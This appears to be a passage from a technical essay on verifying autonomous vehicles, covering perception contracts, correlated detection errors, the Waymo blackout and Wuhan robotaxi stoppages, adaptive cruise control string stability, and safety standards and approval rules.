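Engineers can still test a requirement about the world, such as reporting any pedestrian within 60 metres in under 200 milliseconds, as long as people can agree on the labels for the test images. But to prove that a network meets it, they would need a mathematical link between pedestrians and pixels. Even good detectors fail this requirement, because it covers "any" pedestrian and every known detector misses some. Developers therefore report a score, such as 99% of pedestrians found. The score is useful for comparing detectors, but the planner's designers can't use it to determine what they can rely on at a particular moment.

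### How proofs about parts combine

Engineers who can specify each part can prove things about the whole without analysing it all at once. The method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, works like this:

1. If condition A holds, perception guarantees G.
2. If G holds, the planner and brakes guarantee S.
3. Therefore, if A holds, the car satisfies S.

In the following-distance example, A might be dry weather and a clean sensor, G a speed reading at most 2 m/s too high, and S no rear-end collision. The planning team can prove line 2 from the RSS formula, after subtracting 2 m/s from the speed reading, without knowing how perception works. If the perception team later replaces its detector, it has to prove only line 1 again. The method also exposes mismatches before anyone drives the car, such as a planner designed for fresher object data than the detector is guaranteed to supply.

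Hard braking tips the front of a car downwards and changes the camera's view. Through this kind of feedback, the planner's actions can violate the assumption A, on which the perception guarantee depends. A therefore has to cover every effect the car's own actions might have on its sensors.

For a learned detector, we have no proof of line 1. A guarantee has to hold for every input that satisfies A, and a detector that is right 99.9% of the time doesn't meet that standard. If the planner's designers assume G anyway, the proof in line 2 is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the real car. Cruise's software relied on this kind of unsupported assumption when it misread a collision and acted as if the reported point of impact were certain.

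Kästner and colleagues compare learned parts with software that calculates taxes. One module might compute a person's income and another the deductions, and each result is either right or wrong for its input. When the tax return is wrong, engineers can check each module and find the one at fault. Correcting a module never makes a correct system worse.

Learned parts have neither advantage. Kästner and colleagues recount an experiment on a program that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, another writes 500 candidate sentences, and a third picks the best. For a photograph of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the first model wrongly listed a computer, and the caption placed the bear on top of one. When researchers corrected the list by hand, the new caption included a person who was not in the picture, apparently because the sentence-writing model gave a higher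 probability to a person wearing glasses than to a bear wearing them. Nobody could say which model was at fault because none of the three had a specification.

Kästner and colleagues don't conclude that engineers should give up dividing systems into parts. Ordinary software often has vague or wrong specifications too, and telephone engineers learned to cope with feature interactions. The researchers suggest testing the whole system, restricting how parts can affect each other, and choosing safe defaults, such as obeying the lowest of several suggested speeds. The advice is sensible, but the lowest-speed rule can only select from the speeds suggested. If they all come from an object list that omits a pedestrian, even the lowest may be too fast.

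*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of about 30 specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem and lists black-box components among the obstacles. Meanwhile, researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing guarantee.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

One substitute is a table of how often the network is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tried this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), using an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight on.

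The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers, and sorted its estimates into a few classes. These are the results for the plane's heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

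TaxiNet is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one, possibly because of where the camera sits. This difference is the most useful information here, and a single accuracy score of 70% would hide it.

The researchers then replaced the camera and the network in their model with the tables. At each step, the model draws a random estimate using the measured probabilities, the controller reacts to it, and the plane moves. Because the model has few states, a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate exactly how likely the plane is to end up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned by more than 35 degrees.

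The first two steps are simple enough to work out by hand from the published tables. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Errors in the two estimates make the controller turn right about 27% of the time. The plane now points right, and there is a 3.7% chance that further errors make it turn right again, which counts as turning too far in the model. The chance of turning too far within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. This calculation shows how to get a probability for the whole system from a table of perception errors, but the result isn't the risk for a real aircraft, because the model has only three headings.

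Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's activity for patterns that had accompanied errors in earlier tests. If it finds one, the system rejects the image and takes another. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and the heading estimate was 76% accurate on those, up from 70%. In the two-step example, this lowers the probability of turning too far from about 1% to 0.4%. A modest gain in accuracy can more than halve the danger because the accident requires several errors in a row.

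The method treats the network as a black box, and one calculation covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. But when the researchers calculated how uncertain the result was, given the limited number of images, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours. The method also assumes that the plane will meet the same mix of conditions as the test images, so a table made in summer may be wrong in snow.

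*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this by building a separate table for each environmental condition. An average can look acceptable because good results on sunny days offset poor ones in fog, even though the plane must also be safe in fog. Separate tables show the difference, but somebody must choose the conditions and collect enough images of each.

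### Perception contracts

Another substitute is to start from the planner's needs and work out how wrong perception can be before the car becomes unsafe. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls this limit a perception contract. Hsieh, Li and colleagues developed an early version in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* because they did not expect complete formal proofs about perception to be possible in the foreseeable future.

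A contract M gives, for every true state x of the car and its surroundings, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance.** In every state x, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness.** If the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the car stays safe.

Together, correctness and conformance supply the missing first line of the assume-guarantee argument. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion, but conformance depends on images, so they can only test it. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge this division.

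The acceptable error can vary from moment to moment. In the RSS example, a car with a gap of 40 metres is safe for the moment whatever speed it reads for the car ahead. At 25.7 metres, any overestimate could let it drive too close. Similarly, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger position error than one near the edge, but an ordinary accuracy score counts errors of the same size equally in either position. Astorga and colleagues derived contracts for a lane-following electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The contracts also reliably identified safe estimates on images from later drives.

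Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, show how much testing conformance requires. If a share p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, the true share p is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To be 99% sure that the true pass rate is no more than one percentage point below the measured rate, testers need about 23,000 samples. For a margin of one in a million, the same formula requires 2.3 trillion. If no sample fails, a more favourable calculation reduces this to 4.6 million, but the samples must still represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Contracts make it clear what to test, but ruling out very rare failures still takes many samples.

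Li, Yang and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera and to a racing drone. When the network's errors were too large for a proof, their program narrowed the range of conditions and tried again, until it found either a range in which the proof worked or an example of failure. It flagged low sun as one of the dangerous conditions.

A newer version searches directly for an operational design domain. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, require the landing aircraft to keep getting closer to its planned path until it is within about 3.6 metres. They tested this with simulated images under different lighting and with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, to which they added varying amounts of snow. A combination of light and sun angle could be unsafe even when conditions on either side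 of it were safe, so a minimum brightness would not have defined the design domain correctly.

These contracts are all used before the vehicle sets off. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a program that uses one while the car is driving. The contract gives the acceptable estimates for each true state, but the true state is unknown on the road, so the program works backwards from the network's estimate. It lists the true states that could have produced that estimate and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 metres and the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33, the controller acts as if it were 24.

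The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and follow another vehicle. It used the RSS formula for emergency braking. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods to make 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real perception networks it was safe in nine, all in clear weather. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish.

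Miao and colleagues proved that the correction keeps the car safe if the true state is always on the list. In tests on new data, the true state was on the list 91.2% of the time, and it was missing at some point in all 12 failures. The five kinds of bad weather were extreme by design, so we can infer little about ordinary driving from the failure rate.

The results also depended heavily on the steering method:

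| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Rescued by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (aims at a point further along the lane) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (corrects heading and distance from the lane centre) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

All three methods used the same networks and correction on the same roads in the same weather, and all were safe with perfect perception. A team that tested the correction only with the third method would have thought it flawless. This interaction between perception and control suggests that a contract should apply only to the controller it was tested with.

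### Requirements set by what people can see

Contracts need a precise model of the controller, which a large learned planner doesn't provide. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022) used human perception as the reference instead. They proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions about it, it shouldn't affect the network's decisions either.

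To make the specification testable, one study measured how much a photograph can visibly change before people get worse at saying what it shows. About 2,000 people looked at photographs altered in eight ways, with effects such as blur or changes in brightness, at increasing strength. Up to the limit found for people, the network has to meet two requirements: its accuracy must not fall, and its answers must stay the same as for the original photographs. The second requirement can catch a network that makes new mistakes while correcting an equal number of old ones.

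The researchers checked 13 existing image-recognition networks against these requirements and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. They did not have to define a pedestrian or a car in terms of pixels, because they used the people's answers instead.

The requirements have gaps. They concern changes to an image, so a network that fails to recognise a person in the original photograph could still pass the second requirement by missing that person in every altered version. They also come from people looking at single pictures, whereas a driver watches a moving scene. Where people disagree, as they might about a few scattered cones, there is no clear human answer to copy. Human eyesight is also too low a standard when a lidar can detect something in the dark that a person can't see.

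### When misses are not independent

Driving software has many chances to detect the same pedestrian, so the danger of a small error rate depends on whether the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, the chance of missing the same person three times running is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, only if the misses are independent.

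Consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. If the detector missed someone because of a dark coat against a dark hedge, the coat and the hedge are still there a tenth of a second later. All the detectors in this table miss 1% of frames:

| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing three frames running |
|---|---|
| Every miss is independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After a miss, the next frame has a 50% chance of a miss | 1 in 400 |
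| After a miss, the next frame has a 90% chance of a miss | 1 in 123 |
| The detector never sees one pedestrian in 100 and always sees the rest | 1 in 100 |

These detectors get the same score on a test that counts frames, although the last is ten thousand times worse than the first at the task that matters.

Reporting a separate error rate for each kind of weather solves part of the problem. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of frames in clear weather and 10% in fog, and fog accounts for 9% of driving. The average is again about 1%. Even if misses within the fog are independent, the chance of three in a row is about one in 11,000 across all driving. A separate error rate for fog would reveal this risk, but not the one from the dark coat.

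The taxiing study has the same weakness. When the guard rejects an image, the model assumes that the next image has an 82% chance of passing, regardless of earlier rejections. The system gives up after ten rejections in a row, which under this assumption would happen about once in 30 million attempts. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it is likely to cause the other nine. The model also treats steering errors as independent, so the 1% chance of turning too far could be quite inaccurate.

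Using different sensors is a better source of independence than using more frames. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once in a billion hours, which nobody could confirm by driving. They proposed three separate systems, each using a different technology, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, and raises a dangerous false alarm with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most

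6·c·p²

where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. If the failures are independent, c is 1, and a value for p of one in 100,000 is good enough. Engineers could check each system with something like 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

They argued that c should be small because the sensors fail for different reasons. In bad weather, for example, a camera can miss a car, while a lidar is more likely to report an object that isn't there. That argument is reasonable for weather, but systems with different sensors can share other causes of failure. If developers trained all three systems on examples with the same labels, and those labels had no category for a person pushing a bicycle, all three might misjudge that person at the same time.

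If c were 100, the error rate would be 60 times the target. Testing can hardly determine c, because two independent systems this good would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. The saving in test data therefore depends on an argument about physics and training data that the test data can't confirm.

Developers can measure consecutive misses directly by counting pedestrians instead of frames and recording the longest run of misses for each pedestrian while the car still has time to brake. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pedestrian in a million is missed for three consecutive frames, they would need data on about three million different pedestrians, with no such run among them.

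## Many vehicles at once: the San Francisco blackout and cruise-control queues

A detector tends to miss the same pedestrian in several consecutive frames because the misses share a cause, such as a dark coat. Failures across a fleet can share causes too, because the cars run the same software, drive the same streets and rely on the same people for help. Hundreds of cars can therefore get into difficulty at once, even if any one of them would have had no trouble alone.

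### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped where they were. Fortune reported that some stood in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before it goes. On the day of the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent far more of these requests than usual. The agents fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer blocked the street.

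At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stopped. On 9 January its representative told state regulators that this was a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission figures and a timeline. The city's transport agency replied with its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

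| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
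| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives most of its reports of problem cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo pointed out that many stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

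The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle. Emergency workers moved cars out of the way at least four times, although Waymo knew of only two. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold.

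### A check that works for one car

The confirmation rule is sensible for a single car. A junction with dead lights is risky, and a second opinion usually takes little time. The agent can be wrong, as one was about a school bus in Austin, but asking still seems worthwhile.

The delay from a confirmation check depends on how many other cars are requesting one at the same moment, which a test of one car cannot show. A company can manage with far fewer agents than cars only because cars usually need help at different times. In a blackout, they all encounter dark traffic signals at once. Waymo set up the checks when its service was small, and said they had worked in smaller outages. They would probably have worked again with a smaller fleet or more agents, so this was an interaction failure, in which the cars delayed one another by competing for the same agents.

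The emergency hotline, a separate safeguard, failed at the same time. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said the hotline was slow to answer because of the same surge in requests from its cars. The number of stopped cars therefore delayed the people who most needed one moved.

### How a queue gets out of hand

This can happen abruptly. In an invented example, 20 agents serve 800 cars and take 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute.

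At 30 requests a minute, a car waits about one second on average for a free agent. At 38 a minute, the average wait is about 23 seconds. Both figures come from the standard formula for requests that arrive at random. At the higher rate, the agents still have some spare time, but so little that the queue takes much longer to clear when several requests arrive close together.

Then the lights go out, and the cars send requests more often. They would send 60 a minute if no car had to wait, so the backlog begins to grow by 20 a minute. With an endless supply of cars, it would reach 600 requests in half an hour and keep growing.

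A finite fleet puts a cap on the backlog, because a car that is already waiting sends no new request. At 60 requests a minute, each of the 800 cars asks about once every 13 minutes. Once only 533 cars are still moving, they send 40 requests a minute and the agents can keep up. The other 267 are stopped, and each new request takes about six minutes to reach an agent. In general, when the cars ask faster than the agents can answer,

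share of the fleet stopped = 1 − (answers per minute) / (requests per minute if no car had to wait)

which is 1 − 40/60, or a third.

Cars that block each other make this worse. Suppose a quarter of the answers go to cars that are blocked by another robotaxi and have to send another request later. Then only 30 answers a minute are useful, and half the fleet stops.

The formula also shows that hiring agents in proportion to the fleet would not be enough. If the company doubled both, a third of its cars would still stop, leaving twice as many stopped cars on the same streets.

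Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty, but not how many requests they handle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say.

### Competing explanations

Some experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's later account does not support this, because it describes requests that reached the agents but were answered late. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, which fits either a slow queue or a connection that failed and came back.

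Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He did not think the cars' software had failed, but he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began. In the queue example, the backlog reaches about 90% of its final size within half an hour, so an hour is too long. But suspending rides does not clear the streets, because the cars still have to park or drive home past the same dark signals. Most of the city's reports came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending service would have helped most before 5 p.m., for example at 3 p.m., when Waymo's own facilities were losing power.

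In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested that poor management of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the event, and thought this would be hard to untangle if the company treated each car as independent. Suppose three cars are stuck in a line and the front car was the last to ask for help. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, no car can move until the third request is answered. A system that took account of the cars' positions would help the front car first.

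Smith called this speculation, but Waymo's later statements give it some support. The company told the March hearing that it had since introduced a kind of triage for operational problems. Koopman's and Smith's explanations are also compatible with Waymo's own. There were too many requests, the company reacted slowly, and it may have answered them in a poor order.

They disagree more about whether Waymo should have seen the problem coming. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Waymo also had an earlier warning about its hotline. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company before it acted.

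### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff could react sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as blacked out. The cars then receive the reason the signals are dark and request confirmation less often.

Marking the region is probably the more effective of the two. In the queue example, halving the cars' requests from 60 to 30 a minute would cut the wait from six minutes to about one second. Doubling the number of agents would also clear the backlog, but a company can hardly find 20 trained people within minutes of a power cut.

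However, the change removes some of the checks Waymo had added for safety. A blacked-out region may contain signals that still work. If low sun hides a red light there, a car that expects dead signals might treat the junction as a four-way stop and drive through. Waymo has not explained how it guards against this.

The remedy also addresses only one cause of mass stoppages. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. In *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, Clark (2026) linked the failures to holiday gridlock. A warning about dead traffic lights doesn't help a car with a flat battery. But a traffic jam, like a blackout, affects many cars at the same time, so the company has to retrieve them all at once.

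### A hundred stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

Three months after the San Francisco blackout, there was another mass stoppage, this time in Wuhan, China. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people there began to report that Baidu robotaxis were stopping in traffic. Police said that more than 100 had stopped because of a "system malfunction" and that nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

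Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), but two unofficial explanations have appeared. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, a Vietnamese news report that puts the number of cars at about 200, cites an unnamed source who said that a Baidu engineer had ordered the cars to stop in order to collect data.

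In both explanations, many cars shared either a connection or a command. If the first explanation is right, Wuhan's problem was harder than San Francisco's, where Waymo's agents answered late, because a car that has lost its connection gets no answer however many agents are on duty.

Stopping when the connection fails is dangerous even for one car in the middle lane of a fast road, though it can seem cautious for a single car on a quiet street. A hundred cars that stop at once can also block the route of anyone sent to help them. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition is too loose to give much protection in these cases, and Smith has argued for four years that it needs a minimum standard.

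China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles and told cities to carry out safety reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Officials resumed issuing permits after the reviews ended in late June. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on 3 August that Baidu's service had returned to three districts of Wuhan, about four months after the stoppage. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require an ADS to respond sensibly using only its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This should help if the link breaks or the remote agents are overwhelmed, but not if the fault is a valid command to stop.

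### Small slowdowns that grow

Cars can also interfere with each other without sharing staff or a connection. Researchers have measured a simple example on real roads in cars using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front.

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 50 mph and the first slows to 44. The second responds a moment late. By the time it has slowed to 44, the gap is too short, so it has to drop below 44 for a while to open the gap again. The third car faces a larger slowdown than the second did, and the same thing happens behind it.

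Engineers describe this with a gain, the size of the speed change in one car divided by the size in the car ahead. The gain depends on frequency, meaning how quickly the speed rises and falls. A line of cars is string stable if no frequency is amplified from one car to the next, so that the gain is never greater than 1. If the gain is 1.2, then after seven following cars the slowdown is

1.2⁷ ≈ 3.6

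times its original size. The first car's 6 mph becomes about 21 mph, and the last car drops from 50 to below 30. With a gain of 0.9, the last car would slow by less than 3 mph.

A passenger in any one of these cars would notice little wrong, because each car keeps its distance and brakes only slightly harder than the one ahead. But these small differences add up, and at the back of a long line traffic may slow almost to a halt with no visible cause. Traffic engineers call this a phantom jam.

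### Road tests of seven cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makers for *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). They drove each behind a lead car that changed speed in set patterns, such as a switch between 55 and 49 mph or a five-second dip of up to 20 mph. Accurate GPS receivers tracked both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving.

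The makers' control software was secret, so the researchers fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − T·v) + k₂(v_lead − v)

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap when both cars are stopped, and T is the extra gap, in seconds, that the car is set to keep. The two cars' speeds are v and v_lead. k₁ sets how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a delay of up to a second in sensing the car ahead.

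Without the delay, the gain G at a frequency ω follows from the equation:

G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

This is never greater than 1 if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With the values Gunter and colleagues published, the left side is about 0.3 to 0.9 for the seven cars, well below 2. The sensing delay makes the instability worse. The researchers included the delay in their own analysis and found all seven cars string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

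They then checked the result with a computer-controlled car leading seven identical production cars at 50 mph, with the seven set to their shortest gap. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each car behind braked more than the one in front. The last had slowed by 25 mph when its cruise control reached its minimum speed and returned control to the driver. That is an average gain of about 1.23 per car.

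The model had predicted a milder result, with the last car slowing to about 33 mph and its cruise control still on. So even tests on pairs of cars underestimated what a longer line would do. A test of one line of cars, all the same model and at the closest following setting, cannot show how large the error usually is.

String-unstable cars do not amplify every disturbance. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 electric car was also string unstable, but calculated that moderately long lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances. According to the gain formula, for the model used in the eight-car test, speed changes that repeat less often than about once every 20 seconds grow, while more frequent ones shrink.

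The cars were from 2015 and 2018, so the results do not describe every system now on sale. The researchers did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also cause phantom jams and might have done worse.

### Ways to stop the growth

The condition for string stability suggests two remedies. One is a longer gap. With its other settings unchanged, the car in the eight-car test would need a T of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8, and more once the sensing delay is included. That would add at least 37 metres to the gap at 50 mph, and other drivers would often pull into it.

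Choosing the longest gap setting did not achieve this. It raised T to about two seconds, but the car also reacted more gently, with k₂ roughly halved, so the left side of the condition rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7.

The other remedy is for the car to react more strongly to differences in speed. At the shortest gap, k₂ would have to be about three and a half times as large. The ride would be less smooth, and the car would respond more to small errors in the measured speed. The brakes and engine must also be able to follow the stronger commands. *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) deals with the control software between the requested acceleration and the car's actual motion. A design that is string stable in theory can lose that stability if the engine responds late.

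Cars can avoid much of this trade-off if they exchange data by radio. A car at the back can then start to slow when the first car does. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which such connected systems were string stable, even with human drivers in the line, but no car on sale had the feature in 2019. They also mention an experiment on a ring-shaped track in which a single automated car smoothed out the stop-and-go waves caused by the human drivers around it.

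### Testing more than one car

A test of two cars can reveal string instability, because each follower in a line amplifies a disturbance by the same small amount. An engineer can measure the amplification for one follower and use it to estimate the growth along the whole line, though the estimate may be somewhat low.

No such shortcut exists for the blackout. In the queue example, the agents would have kept up with ten cars, and those cars' behaviour would have given no sign of trouble at 800. To find the problem beforehand, engineers would have needed to simulate the whole fleet with a realistic number of agents, realistic answer times and streets that stopped cars could block. The simulation could model much of the driving crudely, since the important results are how many cars stop, where and for how long.

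A simulation cannot show how real staff would behave under pressure. San Francisco asked state regulators to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, update the plan as the company grows, and test it with city agencies in discussion exercises and, where requested, on the road. The city also asked for data on the number, duration and location of stops, which it needs to tell whether stopped cars tend to collect near fire stations or on important bus routes.

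Koopman wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. He and Cummings also argued that companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The idea is sound, but a limit based only on total fleet size could miss a company that concentrates its cars in one city. It would be better to base the limit on how many cars a single power cut or network failure could stop at once.

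The drills would have to include several failures at once. On 20 December, the traffic signals, the agents' queue, the emergency hotline and some of Waymo's own facilities all had problems within a few hours. A drill in which calls to the hotline were answered promptly and every car had a powered depot to return to would have gone much better than the real evening did.

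## How safety standards and safety cases deal with interactions

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence from drills and fleet simulations is enough to let a vehicle onto public roads. Standards and approval rules shape that decision by setting out what a manufacturer must analyse and document. They deal in great detail with parts that break, but in much less detail with working parts that are incompatible with each other.

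### Three standards and the gap between them

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, rating each dangerous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The ratings determine how rigorous the later design and testing must be. The standard covers one kind of interaction directly. When parts share a processor or memory, engineers have to show "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one part won't make another violate a safety requirement. A typical example of interference is a malfunctioning logging program that uses up the processor time perception needs.

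ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, trace such harm to limitations in perception, decision-making or specification. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers then try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they don't know about. Koopman calls the Cruise vehicle's error in locating the impact a "functional insufficiency", a term from this standard.

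Waymo's school-bus failure could fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If Waymo's specification ranked stopping for the bus above making way for it, the ranking in the software was a fault and ISO 26262 applied. If the specification set no priority, it was insufficient and ISO 21448 applied. A company that assigns the two standards to separate teams needs someone to check the conflicts that each team might leave to the other.

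UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no driving test or pass mark. The company must show that it has dealt with interactions and can choose the method.

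Two newer documents build on the ISO standards. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) combines them into a framework for the whole ADS, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers learned components. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already derived requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle, but gives no method for connecting those requirements to a model's performance scores.

*Controlling interactions between components*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, warns that unsafe behaviour can emerge even when every component meets its requirements. It sets two objectives: to identify how interactions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and to manage them so that they don't. The section on ways to demonstrate this contains only the words "To be determined".

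### The approval rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that countries approved identical requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which the EU and Japan apply, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, countries do not have to recognize each other's approvals, and each decides whether to turn the rules into national law.

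The binding version, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rule, published on EUR-Lex, which includes criteria for judging a manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results. China is preparing mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States had no federal safety rule for ADSs in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

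The UN rules require an audited safety management system and test environments that meet what UN News (2026) calls strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road and submit a safety case showing that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with one based on explicit performance metrics. Draft guidance, as summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose how to compare the ADS with a human driver and does not presume that any one method is better.

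NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists six groups of provisions in the draft. Only one mentions interactions, and those are between the ADS and its user. Assessors have to look in the safety case for interactions between components. A proposed amendment would help by making manufacturers document the limitations of each simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Simulation tends to miss timing faults, among other things.

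### One command examined with STPA

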